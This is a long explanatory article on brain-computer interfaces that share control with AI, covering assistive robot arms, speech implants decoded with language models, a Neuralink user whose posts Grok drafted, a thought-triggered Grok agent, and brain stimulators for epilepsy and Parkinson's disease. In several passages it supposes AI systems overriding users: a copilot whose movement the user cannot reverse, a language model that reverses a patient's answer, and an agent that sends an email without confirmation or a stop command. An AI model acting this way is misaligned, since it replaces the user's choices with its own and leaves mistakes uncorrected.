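| Pushes down against the AI, (0, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (0, 0.6) |

If the user does nothing, the cursor keeps moving up whether the AI's share of control, a, is 0.3 or 0.8. Pushing down reverses the movement when a is 0.3, but not when it is 0.8. If both commands are equally strong, the vertical movement is 2a − 1, so the user cannot reverse it once a exceeds 0.5.

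Designers can give the user a way to stop the movement without changing how control is split between the user and the AI. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, tested a robot arm in which the blending rule set only the direction. The joystick set the speed, so letting go of it stopped the arm even when the AI fully controlled its direction.

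Many systems also vary a with the AI's confidence. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, worked with two people who had tetraplegia, which is paralysis affecting all four limbs, and electrodes in their brains. A camera found the objects on a table, and the software placed an imaginary cone 25 cm long around the best approach to each one. Outside the cones the user had full control of where the hand went. Inside one, the AI's share was:

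a = 1 / (1 + e^(11.6D − 6.9))

D is the hand's distance from the ideal grasping position, scaled so that it is 1 at the far end of the cone and 0 at the object. The AI's share was about 0.01 when the hand entered at the far end, 0.75 halfway along and 0.999 at the object.

The UCLA copilot is more complicated than a fixed blend. Lee told Hart that it uses a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The copilot's help also depends on the scene and the movement so far, so it can differ for the same brain signal. A single value of *a* therefore wouldn't measure how much of a movement came from the user.

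### What success on known targets leaves open

A high score on the eight-target task shows that the user's intention reached the system, because a copilot that ignored the user and picked a target at random would be right only one time in eight. But choosing one of eight equally likely targets takes only three bits of information, and the AI could supply everything else about the movement.

Two copilots could both hit the requested target every time, even if one lets the cursor rest anywhere and the other always pulls it to the nearest target. Only the first would let a user leave the cursor in an empty corner. The test would not reveal this difference, because nobody taking it wants to leave the cursor there. Similarly, if users always want the block moved, a robot arm that nobody can stop scores as well as one that responds when they change their minds.

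Fernández says the UCLA copilot helps "without taking control away from the user". The speeds and completion rates cannot show whether this is true. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists unknown targets and changing surroundings among the topics for future research.

Downey and colleagues tested choice more directly. They put two blocks 10 cm apart and told one participant which to lift, without telling the software. He lifted the correct block in 22 of 24 attempts with the software's help and 11 of 24 without it. With help, he lifted the wrong block once. They also filmed him moving the hand away from the wrong block after the software had selected it.

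With the AI's share at 0.999, the formula alone would leave a user at the block almost no power to pull away. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) gives the technical details of the same system. When the user's command differed greatly from the AI's plan, the software raised the user's share so that the user could break away. The user also had to command the hand to close, and could refuse a grasp by not doing so. Downey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system that grasped automatically once the hand came near an object and gave the user no way to abort.

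The system built by Downey and colleagues treated any approach to a block as an attempt to pick it up, and it ignored commands to open or close the hand until the hand was in position. Someone who wanted to push the block aside would have had to work against the assistance, and Downey and colleagues suggest letting users turn it on and off. In a fuller test of control, researchers would tell participants to stop or switch targets halfway through some attempts, then measure how often and how quickly the arm followed their commands.

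### How help can increase personal control

Full control of a robot arm is of little use to someone who cannot pick anything up with it. Downey and colleagues asked two participants to move cubes onto a raised platform within two minutes, without telling them when the AI was helping. The first, a 54-year-old woman, succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts alone and 78 per cent with help. The second, a 28-year-old man, never succeeded alone but managed 46 per cent with help. Both also found the task much easier with help.

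The woman could once control up to ten separate aspects of the arm's movement. Her implant's signals had worsened over 31 months until she could control only four, and the software made up for some of the loss. In successful assisted attempts, the two participants had complete control 51 per cent of the time on average. The AI assisted mainly when the hand had to line up with a cube.

Muelling and colleagues, whose results partly overlap with these, also had their first participant open a door. The BCI gave no command for rotating the wrist, so the software turned the handle after the hand had gripped it. The participant then commanded the pull. People don't consciously choose the angle of every finger when they open a door with their own hand. If the user decides whether to open the door and can stop partway, leaving the wrist to the software takes away little personal control and makes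 a new action possible.

Some users still prefer to do more themselves. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries operated a robot arm either manually or automatically. The automatic version took less effort, but average satisfaction was higher with manual control. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, however, found that users of a brain-controlled system liked full automation best. Manual control through noisy brain signals may be too tiring to enjoy. But with full automation, a single decoding error could make the robot do the wrong task.

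One solution is to let users choose the AI's share of the movement. Collier and colleagues gave 24 people a dial to set it while they picked up objects with the joystick-controlled arm. In 54 per cent of attempts, the average setting was at or near 0.5, where the dial had started. Participants chose close to full assistance in about 20 per cent of attempts and none in about 5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced these choices. If so, a supplier that sets the default would in practice decide how much of the movement most users make.

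### Whether the movement feels like one's own

Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an action the *sense of agency*. It normally depends partly on sensations from the moving body, which a person steering a cursor by brain activity does not have.

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015), 15 healthy volunteers wore EEG electrodes and imagined clenching their left or right hand to move a cursor left or right. After each attempt, they said whether they had felt in control of the cursor. In the first of two experiments, they said yes 84 per cent of the time when the cursor followed the decoded signal immediately. The figure fell to 58 per cent with a delay of 3.75 seconds, and to between 20 and 34 per cent when the computer reversed the cursor's direction.

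In some attempts the cursor moved at random, regardless of brain activity. On average, people still said they had controlled it in 39 per cent of these attempts, though individuals varied widely. They tended to report control when the cursor happened to spend most of its time moving in the requested direction. How well the decoder had read their brain signals made almost no difference to their answers.

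If an AI copilot moves the cursor where users want, they could feel that they moved it themselves, even if the AI did nearly all the work. *Mine Works Better* cites an experiment on this effect with a robotic avatar. When researchers added faked successes that raised the apparent success rate from 80 to 90 per cent, participants' average rating of their own agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7.

Results from joystick experiments conflict on whether assistance strengthens or weakens people's sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), 60 people followed an unpredictably moving target while a computer secretly reduced their errors. Their sense of agency increased with assistance and began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90 per cent of the error. In the experiment by Collier and colleagues, participants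 felt less agency as the AI contributed more, even though the arm took a shorter path.

One difference is that the people with the robot arm knew they were getting help, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* cites evidence that useful help can strengthen the sense of agency even when people know about it, though it notes that this may not happen if they already feel firmly in control. Someone guiding an arm by joystick towards a can on a table may need little help, and may notice mainly that the arm isn't going where the joystick points.

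Many BCI users have little control to begin with. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, seven people who used an EEG headset reported only partial or low control, and one attributed key presses to "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence or whatever you call it". For users like these, a good copilot might well strengthen the sense of agency. Downey and colleagues report that their two participants could tell when the help was active but never complained that it interfered with what they meant to do.

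Evidence from people with implants is otherwise scarce. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes a man with tetraplegia whose implant decodes hand movements and produces them by stimulating his muscles. Activity in his motor cortex varied with his ratings of agency and with whether the feedback matched the movement. This suggests that the feeling of agency corresponds to measurable brain activity, but not that it tracks who controlled the hand. A supplier could make users feel more in control by improving the copilot's guesses without making them any better able to refuse its movements.

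### Linking soldiers to AI

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which partly funded Muelling and colleagues, has also pursued brain interfaces for able-bodied soldiers. In 2019 it funded six teams to develop versions that need no surgery, with possible uses including drone control and cyber defence. DARPA justifies them by arguing that drones, AI and cyberattacks could make a conflict move too fast for people to manage with existing equipment. But brain interfaces are not necessarily fast. The volunteers in the experiment by Evans and colleagues took more than three seconds to send a cursor left or right, which conveys at most 0.3 bits a second. Even the rates Neuralink claims for its implants only match those of a computer mouse. For a soldier with working hands, most of the time saved would probably come from letting the AI complete the action.

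Critics object that faster action leaves less time for human judgement. A soldier who gives commands more quickly could spend the extra time checking the target, but an army whose opponent has the same equipment will be tempted to fire sooner. The soldier might not notice how little of the decision was his. Participants tested by Ueda and colleagues still felt in control when a computer was removing most of their errors, although following a bar on a screen is very different from firing a weapon. Military orders could also weaken the soldier's sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* cites research in which both the people acting under coercive instructions and the people giving them felt less agency. A soldier with half a second to cancel a strike might stop one that looked wrong immediately, but he could not find out whether the truck on his screen was carrying wounded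 people.

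## Speech implants joined to a language model and an AI agent

When an AI completes a movement, the user can see whether the arm is heading for the right object. A speech implant also completes what the user begins. Brain signals often leave it unclear which word the user meant, so the software chooses words that are likely in the user's language. Two people with Neuralink implants have also connected what they write or say to Grok, which drafted replies for one and operated a computer for the other.

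### From brain activity to a sentence

To speak, a person sends commands from the motor cortex, a strip of the brain's surface, to the muscles of the lips, tongue and larynx. People who have lost their speech to ALS or a stroke can often still produce these commands, even though the muscles no longer respond properly. Surgeons place electrodes in the areas that produce them. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, describe a system that works in four steps:

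1. Arrays of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 mm long, pick up the firing of nearby brain cells. A computer measures the activity at each electrode every 10 or 20 milliseconds.
2. A neural network turns this activity into sounds. Every 80 milliseconds it gives a probability for silence and for each of 39 phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another.
3. A language model searches for the most likely sequence of words. It uses a dictionary of up to 125,000 words and statistics from web pages about which words tend to follow which.
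4. The words appear on a screen, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud.

Engineers have to train the network to match one person's brain signals to speech sounds. They show the person sentences to say and match the signals to those sentences rather than to a recording, because the person's speech is unintelligible or absent. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink did this with Kenneth Shock, a man with ALS who received his implant in January 2026. He first tried to say the sentences aloud, then mouthed them, and finally only imagined saying them. A computer now speaks his words in a copy of his voice.

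Researchers at the University of California, Davis, built a system that produces a voice while the user is still trying to speak. Scientific American reports that each word came within 10 milliseconds of the brain activity behind it, and that the user could stress words, use a questioning tone and hum a few notes. The researchers, quoted by Neurotech Reports, compare their earlier text system to text messaging because it delays the conversation. The delay can be useful because software that waits for the end of a sentence can use the later words to correct the earlier ones, which a system that speaks within 10 milliseconds cannot do.

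### How a language model can reverse an answer

Suppose a doctor asks a man with a speech implant whether he can bear a higher dose of a drug, and he tries to say "I can take it." In an American accent, "I can't take it" may differ by little more than an extra T, which runs into the T of "take". The software compares the two sentences by multiplying two numbers:

score = P(signals | words) × P(words)

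The first number measures how well the recorded signals fit the words. The second is how probable the language model considers the words before it takes the signals into account. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Sentence | Fit with the signals | Probability of the words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can take it | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| I can't take it | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.012 |

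The signals are a better match for what the man meant, but the synthetic voice says the opposite because the language model rates "I can't take it" as three times as likely. The doctor hears a fluent sentence and has no reason to doubt it. With clearer signals, say 0.8 against 0.2, the scores would be 0.008 and 0.006, and the system would choose the right sentence.

A language model usually helps, since without one the user would produce many strings of near-words. But its corrections favour what people commonly write, so a user needs clearer brain signals to say something unusual than to say something expected.

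An experiment by Kunz and colleagues shows how much the decoded words depend on the language model. Two participants looked at a grid of coloured shapes and silently counted the shapes of one kind, which always numbered between 10 and 20. When the researchers used a language model that allowed only the number words from one to twenty, the decoded numbers tended to rise during the count. When they used a general model with a 125,000-word vocabulary, they decoded an average of only 0.45 number words per count from one participant and two from the other.

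### Can an implant pick up private inner speech?

Most speech implants require the user to try to speak, which tires people with weak muscles. Decoding inner speech, the words a person only imagines saying, would take less effort, but the decoder could also pick up words the user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues studied both possibilities with two women and two men aged 33 to 68. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. The youngest, a man on a ventilator, could move only his eyes.

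In a test with seven short words, brain activity during inner speech looked like a weaker version of the activity during attempted speech. For the oldest participant, a simple decoder identified the word 98 per cent of the time when she tried to say it and 73 per cent when she imagined saying it. Guessing would have been right 14 per cent of the time. The same brain areas responded to words that participants heard or read silently.

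Three participants then imagined whole sentences while the system decoded them in real time. The researchers measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. With 125,000 words, the two participants who tried it had rates between 26 and 54 per cent. Despite these errors, participants preferred inner speech because it took less physical effort.

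In those tests, the researchers told people what to say to themselves. They also looked for unprompted inner speech by setting tasks in which people tend to use words silently. The oldest participant had to remember a row of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The researchers could identify each direction from her brain activity while she waited, with better than chance accuracy. They could not do this when she had to remember a single arrow or a drawing made of three lines, which she could more easily hold in mind as a picture. The effect was weaker in another participant.

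Kunz and colleagues also asked two participants to think about things such as song lyrics or a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced an average of 22 words for one and nine for the other, mostly gibberish. They did not publish the output, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched what the participants had been thinking.

When the same two people tried to clear their minds, the decoder still produced about six words for one and five for the other. It may have picked up some stray thoughts, but a language model can also produce words from noise, so such a transcript may not be a record of what the person was thinking.

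*Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), a Russian news report, states that Neuralink's implant does not read thoughts, because the user must perform a deliberate mental act such as trying to pronounce words. Work by Kunz and colleagues partly supports this, since they did not decode free thought into intelligible sentences. But they found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance. The deliberate act is therefore a reliable safeguard only if engineers train the software to require it.

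Loud inner speech may be the hardest to keep private. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026), eight people in a brain scanner imagined syllables softly or loudly, and activity in speech areas increased with the imagined loudness. Brain scans are much coarser than recordings from implanted electrodes, but the result suggests that a decoder could mistake an angry private remark for something the user wanted to say.

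### Two safeguards

The first safeguard Kunz and colleagues tested is for people who communicate by trying to speak. Average brain activity differs between attempted and inner speech, even in the man who could move only his eyes. The researchers used this difference to train a neural network on both kinds of speech, labelling attempted speech with its phonemes and inner speech as silence. On stored recordings, the network ignored inner speech with high accuracy and decoded attempted speech about as well as before. They have not yet tested it with someone using the implant in real time.

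This training can't protect a person who communicates by inner speech, because it would block the words they want to send. For these users, the researchers tested an imagined unlocking phrase, "chittychittybangbang", which few people would think by accident. The system gave no output unless it detected the phrase. The oldest participant imagined 40 sentences with the phrase in front and the same 40 without it, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials. Once unlocked, however, it got 43 per cent of the words wrong, even with a 50-word vocabulary.

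The phrase looks promising, but 80 trials with one person can't show how well it would work all day. Only 40 of these tested whether the system stayed locked. Even if it never unlocked by mistake in those 40, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as about 7 per cent. The researchers also set the language model to give the phrase a 50 per cent probability, which matched how often it occurred in the test. In daily life, a user might have hundreds of private thoughts for every sentence she wanted to send, so the model would need a different setting.

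### Bradford Smith and the authorship of his replies

Smith was the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, in November 2024, and the first with ALS. He cannot speak, so he types with a cursor that he moves by imagining movements of his hand and jaw. The implant doesn't decode speech. According to t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*, Grok suggests things he could say in conversation and drafted some of the answers he posted on X, Musk's social network.

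In April 2025 Smith invited questions on X, writing "I am typing this with my brain." Some readers noticed that his answers were polished. CAFE reports that he then told MIT Technology Review he had asked Grok to write full answers from a text. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said. CAFE asked whose thoughts they are when an AI completes them. Futurism said Grok might take away some of his autonomy but could also make it much easier for him to express himself.

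Smith's answer establishes that he is responsible for the posts, since he could read each draft before posting it. But readers were asking what it is like to have an experimental implant, so it mattered to them who chose the words. One answer said the cursor had at first behaved like a drunken mouse, and readers couldn't know whether that comparison came from Smith or from Grok. Musk's companies supplied the implant, the chatbot and the social network, so his software may have helped to write a patient's testimonial for his own product. No one has shown that Grok made the answers more favourable, and Smith was already enthusiastic about the implant.

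It is harder to make sure that the words are the user's own in live conversation. t3n quotes Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington who studies the ethics of brain implants, as saying that there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Smith can reject a suggestion that is nearly right, but then he has to type his own reply while the other person waits. If Grok offers four replies, Smith's choice conveys at most two bits, however long the reply is. He may have meant only "yes, thanks", but the listener hears warmth or a joke that he accepted because it was quicker. After months of this, a new friend's impression of Smith's personality might be partly based on Grok's words.

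One remedy would be to tell listeners that an AI suggests some of the words. Neuralink has tested an optional greeting for phone calls, which says that the caller uses an assistive communication device, and a similar message could mention the AI. But people who use autocorrect or email templates don't have to announce it, and a rule that applied only to disabled people would be unfair. Strict checks make more sense where the exact answer has serious consequences. Smith decided to go on living with a breathing tube when his lungs failed, before he had the implant. If a patient made such a decision through a chatbot, doctors would need to confirm that the answer was his own, for example by asking the question again in a different form with the suggestions switched off.

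### An agent that starts with an imagined phrase

Neuralink published its account of the session with the VOICE participant on 29 October 2026. In passages quoted in NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación*, the company says its engineers wanted to prototype as many features as possible to improve communication by thought. Tesla Mag's summary of the account puts the number of features at eight. One was the Grok agent, which the man starts by imagining "Hey Neuralink" and a task. Infobae's *Neuralink logra que una persona se comunique por teléfono mediante señales cerebrales* (2026) reports that the company calls this an early demonstration of how brain implants could let people interact more directly with AI. In a video described by 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), the agent takes over the screen and opens YouTube, a task in which a mistake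 would do little harm.

During the same session, the engineers replaced the button the man had pressed to start and stop speech decoding with software that detects when he is trying to speak. CHIP points out that this is useful for people with ALS, who gradually lose control of their muscles and may eventually be unable to press a button. But the button also gave the man a clear way to keep his words private. The software has to monitor his brain activity even while he is silent, and he has to trust it to distinguish attempted speech from thought.

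The reports describe the man both as trying to speak and as imagining speech, and the difficulty depends on which he does. If he tries to speak, the software could use the difference in brain activity that Kunz and colleagues found. If he only imagines the words, the brain activity may look much like that of his private inner speech.

The phrase "Hey Neuralink" adds a second barrier, since ordinary speech shouldn't start the agent. It is weaker than "chittychittybangbang", because a participant in a Neuralink trial has reasons to use the phrase in conversation. He might start the agent by accident while explaining to his wife on the phone how he uses it.

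Neuralink announced a separate result on X on 28 October, the day before it described the session, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The company said that one trial participant had reached 75 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary speech, in his first week, with a word error rate of 5.8 per cent and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The error rate is much lower than those in the inner-speech study, but the comparison is unfair if the participant was trying to speak rather than only imagining speech. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) warns readers to distinguish Neuralink's prototypes from clinical results, and notes that other groups publish theirs in peer-reviewed papers. The VOICE trial is an early feasibility study due to finish in October 2028, and the company has until October 2029 to report its results, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's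 *NCT07224256*.

The 5.8 per cent error rate applies to speech decoding, not to the agent. CHIP reports that the company has published no detailed data on the accuracy of command recognition or the reliability of the link to Grok, and that only one person has tested the prototypes. If each word had an independent 5.8 per cent chance of being wrong, a ten-word command would contain at least one error 45 per cent of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share would probably be lower. Grok could often work out the meaning despite a wrong "the", but a wrong name or date would be more serious. The system could also miss the starting phrase or detect it by mistake, and Grok could mishandle a correctly decoded command.

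### One goal instead of many movements

凤凰网 explains the appeal of an agent by comparing it with a brain-controlled cursor. A cursor user has to watch the screen throughout and give instructions like "a little to the left" and "click", perhaps dozens of times for one task. With an agent, the user states the goal once and the AI works out the steps. The AI that guides a robot arm also handles detailed work, but it usually has only a few objects on a table to choose from, whereas an agent on a computer can open, write, buy or delete almost anything.

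Suppose the man wants to email a clinic to move Thursday's appointment. If the task takes 60 cursor actions of three seconds each, he needs three minutes of concentration. At 75 words a minute, a ten-word request to the agent would take eight seconds. With the cursor, however, he sees the address, date and message before sending the email. If the decoder turns "Thursday" into "Tuesday" and the agent sends the email straight away, he may discover the mistake only when the clinic replies.

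For someone who is paralysed, the realistic alternative to an agent is often another person. The man's wife, who is also his carer, doesn't ask him to approve every click when she writes an email for him. But she knows which clinic he goes to, asks if something seems odd, and can see from his face when he is unhappy with what she is doing. An agent he can use alone gives him more privacy and independence, provided he can correct it about as easily as he can correct her.

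The man could intervene at several points between the imagined command and its effects. The table compares these points with the published accounts of the prototype.

| Point in the process | What the user could do | What the accounts report |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding starts | Press a button or imagine an unlocking phrase | Automatic detection replaces the button |
| The agent starts | Imagine a starting phrase | "Hey Neuralink", with no figures for missed or false starts |
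| The decoded task appears | Read it, then confirm or correct it | Quick corrections for dictated text, but no mention of checking a task for the agent |
| The agent chooses its steps | Approve or reject the plan | No mention |
| The agent works | Watch it and tell it to stop | The agent works on the screen by itself, with no mention of a stop command |
| The agent is about to send, buy or delete something | Confirm or refuse | No mention |
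| The task is finished | Undo it | No mention |

The prototype may have features that no account mentions, and few people would expect all of these from a three-day session. The man's wife was also there and could presumably have stopped the computer by hand. But a product for people to use on their own would need at least some of these features. If the agent asked for approval at every step, the user would lose most of the time it saves. Asking for a yes or no before it sends, buys or deletes something would take a few seconds and prevent the mistakes that are hardest to undo. The question would have to include the details, because "Send the email?" would not show the user that the email had the wrong date.

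A stop command is harder to design because a decoder that is misreading the user's words may also misread "stop". People who can still move their eyes could use an eye tracker instead, since it doesn't depend on the implant. Smith typed with one before his operation, and a user in his position could stop the agent by looking at a corner of the screen.

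## Brain implants that warn or stimulate by themselves

Some implants for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease act without a command from the user, unlike speech implants, which produce nothing until the user tries to speak or imagines a phrase. They measure brain activity day and night and, when it crosses a limit, deliver a pulse of current or warn the patient that a seizure is likely. Doctors can already prescribe two such treatments that stimulate the brain, responsive stimulation for epilepsy and adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. A warning implant from the Seattle company NeuroVista never got past a trial, but several of its patients have described in detail what it was like to live with.

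### Current that arrives without a command

The FDA approved responsive stimulation in 2013 for adults whose seizures start in one or two known places in the brain and continue despite medication. A surgeon fits a small stimulator into the skull and runs electrodes to those places. The stimulator then checks the electrical activity there for patterns that the patient's doctor has linked to the start of a seizure. One common measure is line length, the average jump between one voltage reading and the next:

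L = (|x₁ − x₀| + |x₂ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|) / n

Readings of 0, 2, 1 and 3 contain jumps of 2, 1 and 2, so L, the average jump, is about 1.7. Readings of 0, 9, −4 and 8 contain jumps of 9, 13 and 12, so L is about 11.3, nearly seven times as high. The stimulator compares the latest value of L with its recent average and, if the rise passes a threshold, sends a burst of pulses that lasts a fraction of a second. It can repeat the burst a set number of times if the abnormal activity continues.

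A patient may receive hundreds of bursts a day, usually without feeling them. Many respond to brief abnormal activity that would never have become a seizure. The doctor chooses the patterns, the threshold and the strength of the current. The patient can't change any of these, but can pause the stimulation by holding a magnet over the implant.

Adaptive deep brain stimulation responds to beta, the brain rhythm that tracks the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Little, Pogosyan and colleagues (2014), in *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe an early version with four steps:

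1. Electrodes deep in the brain record its activity, and filters isolate the frequency at which the patient's own beta rhythm is strongest.
2. A computer smooths the result into a running measure of the rhythm's strength.
3. When this measure crosses a threshold, the computer triggers the stimulator.
4. Over a quarter of a second, the stimulator raises the voltage to a level that doctors have already found effective, and it keeps stimulating until the rhythm weakens.

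The FDA approved a commercial system from the device maker Medtronic in February 2025. It can use two beta thresholds to adjust the current within a range that the doctor sets. If the range is 2 to 3 milliamps, the current rises towards 3 while beta is above the upper threshold, falls towards 2 while beta is below the lower one, and otherwise stays constant.

In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients tried the two-threshold version at home, spending two weeks on adaptive stimulation and two on the ordinary continuous kind. As a group they reported better overall well-being on the adaptive kind, and six chose to keep it. But they knew which kind they were getting, so their expectations may have influenced the ratings. The doctors also had trouble choosing thresholds, and electrical interference sometimes made the stimulator adjust wrongly. *Adaptive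 Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 people, in which adaptive stimulation improved movement by about a third more than continuous stimulation and used about 55 per cent less energy. Other studies in the review found no difference in benefit.

Patients can exercise their right to refuse deep brain stimulation by switching the device off with a handheld controller. If the doctor allows it, they can also choose between stored programmes. But for someone with severe tremor, switching off can bring the shaking back within minutes and take away the use of their hands.

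Neither treatment uses general AI. The stimulators compare a few measurements with limits a doctor has set, and they can't understand language, make plans or choose new goals. NeuroVista's implant used machine learning, but only to estimate how likely a seizure was.

| | Responsive stimulation | Adaptive deep brain stimulation | NeuroVista's implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Activity where seizures start | Strength of the beta rhythm | Activity on the brain's surface |
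| Trigger | A pattern linked to seizures | The rhythm crosses a threshold | A high estimated risk of seizure |
| Response | A short burst of current | More or less current | A red light and a beep |
| Who sets the limits | The doctor | The doctor | The company's engineers |
| What the patient can do | Pause it with a magnet | Switch it off or change programme | Ignore it, mute it or take medication |

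### A red light before a seizure

NeuroVista's implant recorded brain activity but did not stimulate the brain. Sixteen electrodes on the brain's surface sent signals to a unit in the chest, which passed them by radio to a handheld device. A red light on the device meant that a seizure was likely, blue meant that one was unlikely, and white meant that the risk was in between. The patient then decided what to do, whereas a stimulator would have responded by itself.

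DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan (2019), in *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, explain how the company built the warning system. Its engineers tested more than 5,000 ways of measuring the signals, kept 288, and selected a small set for each patient after recording some of that patient's seizures. A light that was red at random 30 per cent of the time would be red for about 30 per cent of seizures, so to rule out lucky guesses, the engineers subtracted the share of seizures expected by chance from the share the algorithm caught. A patient's red light went into use only if it beat chance and caught more than 65 per cent of seizures.

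The trial ran in Melbourne from March 2010 to October 2012. Of the 15 people who received implants, 11 had algorithms good enough to start giving warnings, and eight completed the four-month test of how well the warnings worked. During the test, two of them had seizures only while the light was red.

### Six patients and what they said about control

For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four said the implant had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1 could "push on and do what I wanted to do", such as playing cricket. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

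Patients 3 and 6 reacted most differently. Patient 6 said she could bathe and bake safely and make decisions without worrying about what might happen. She said of the implant, "it was me, it became me". Patient 3 said the device was always beeping and always red, so "I didn't have control over what I was going to do", and she became depressed.

Patient 3's implant couldn't stop her from doing anything, and its warnings may well have been right. The 2021 New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* tells a similar story about Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22. (Both accounts come from the same small group, so they may describe one person.) Galvin had given up dancing on stage because of epilepsy but thought of her seizures as short absences from an otherwise normal life. The implant correctly predicted as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor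 her doctors had known about. She felt as if someone else were inside her head, and was hugely relieved when surgeons took the implant out.

Accurate information can therefore make someone feel less in control, particularly if they can't do much in response. A person who gets a few warnings a month can take a pill and lie down each time, but nobody can do that a hundred times a day.

Gilbert and colleagues suggest that researchers might turn away volunteers who already have trouble fitting their illness into their self-image. This could have spared Patient 3, but it might also have excluded Patient 6, who described benefits from the implant but also said epilepsy had caused her "a lot of depression, anguish". A way to reduce or pause the warnings would have protected Patient 3 without depriving Patient 6 of the implant.

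The interviews show how differently people can react to the same device, but not how common each reaction is. Mark Cook and Terry O'Brien, two of the interview study's four authors, had also led the trial, which NeuroVista funded (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013, *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*). Gilbert has also noticed that in other early trials he sometimes stops hearing from patients who had poor results. Interviews with those who stay in touch may therefore make implants look better than they are.

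### Does stimulation change people's personalities?

Deep brain stimulation acts on the brain directly, so it might affect people more deeply than a warning light does. Gilbert also interviewed 17 patients who had this treatment. Some felt estranged from themselves afterwards. Those who had felt more alienated by their illness beforehand tended to feel more estranged. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* describes two forms of this estrangement. Some patients felt that they had deteriorated and could not stop it, while others felt that they had recovered the person they were before the disease.

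The New Yorker article describes some of the people Gilbert met. One woman felt fifteen years younger and ruptured a disc in her back trying to lift a pool table. Another walked ten kilometres to an appointment nine days after surgery, and her family told her they grieved for the person she used to be. The article also recounts a 2006 French study in which about two thirds of patients had a marriage or relationship break down within two years of surgery, though their intellect and mood did not worsen. One patient said he felt like an electronic doll, and another compared himself to RoboCop under remote control.

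Critics think the evidence that stimulation changes personality is thin. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a review of ten years of work, found 77 relevant publications. Sixty-five were opinion pieces or literature reviews, ten were interview studies, and only two reported original quantitative data.

It is also hard to tell what caused a change. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, a reply to Gilbert's work, points out that Parkinson's disease itself affects mood, motivation and judgement, as can the drugs that treat it. A man who becomes impulsive after surgery might have become impulsive without it. A marriage may also break down because successful treatment means the patient no longer needs a carer, not because the current altered his character. To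 separate these causes, researchers would need to follow similar patients who did not have surgery, and to compare treated patients with the current on and off.

Psychiatric treatment is meant to change the patient in some way. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* calls the debate about personality largely speculative and argues that a patient freed from obsessive thoughts may act more in line with what she wants. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, only a few patients or relatives described a change in personality, such as irritability or selfishness. Some of these changes disappeared within months, others lasted, and some were exaggerations of traits that had appeared earlier in the disease.

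Gilbert and colleagues accept much of this. They write that their interviews don't generalise to other patients, and that nobody should claim to predict a personality change just because someone has an implant. The critics have the stronger case on how often stimulation changes people. But their objections don't make the individual accounts false, and a doctor who warned patients only about proven average effects would leave some of them unprepared.

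### How Rita Leggett lost her implant

Rita Leggett, whose words in the New Yorker article match those of Patient 6, had lived with epilepsy since early childhood. She once fell down stairs during a seizure and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with part of a rib. In November 2010, when she was 49, a surgeon at the Royal Melbourne Hospital gave her a NeuroVista implant. The first warning came while she was at the hairdresser, and she had time to get home to bed.

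She had been having about three seizures a month. During the two-year trial of the implant, she took the drug clonazepam whenever the red light came on and, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, had no seizures. She also began dating online and got married, walking down the aisle without the handheld unit.

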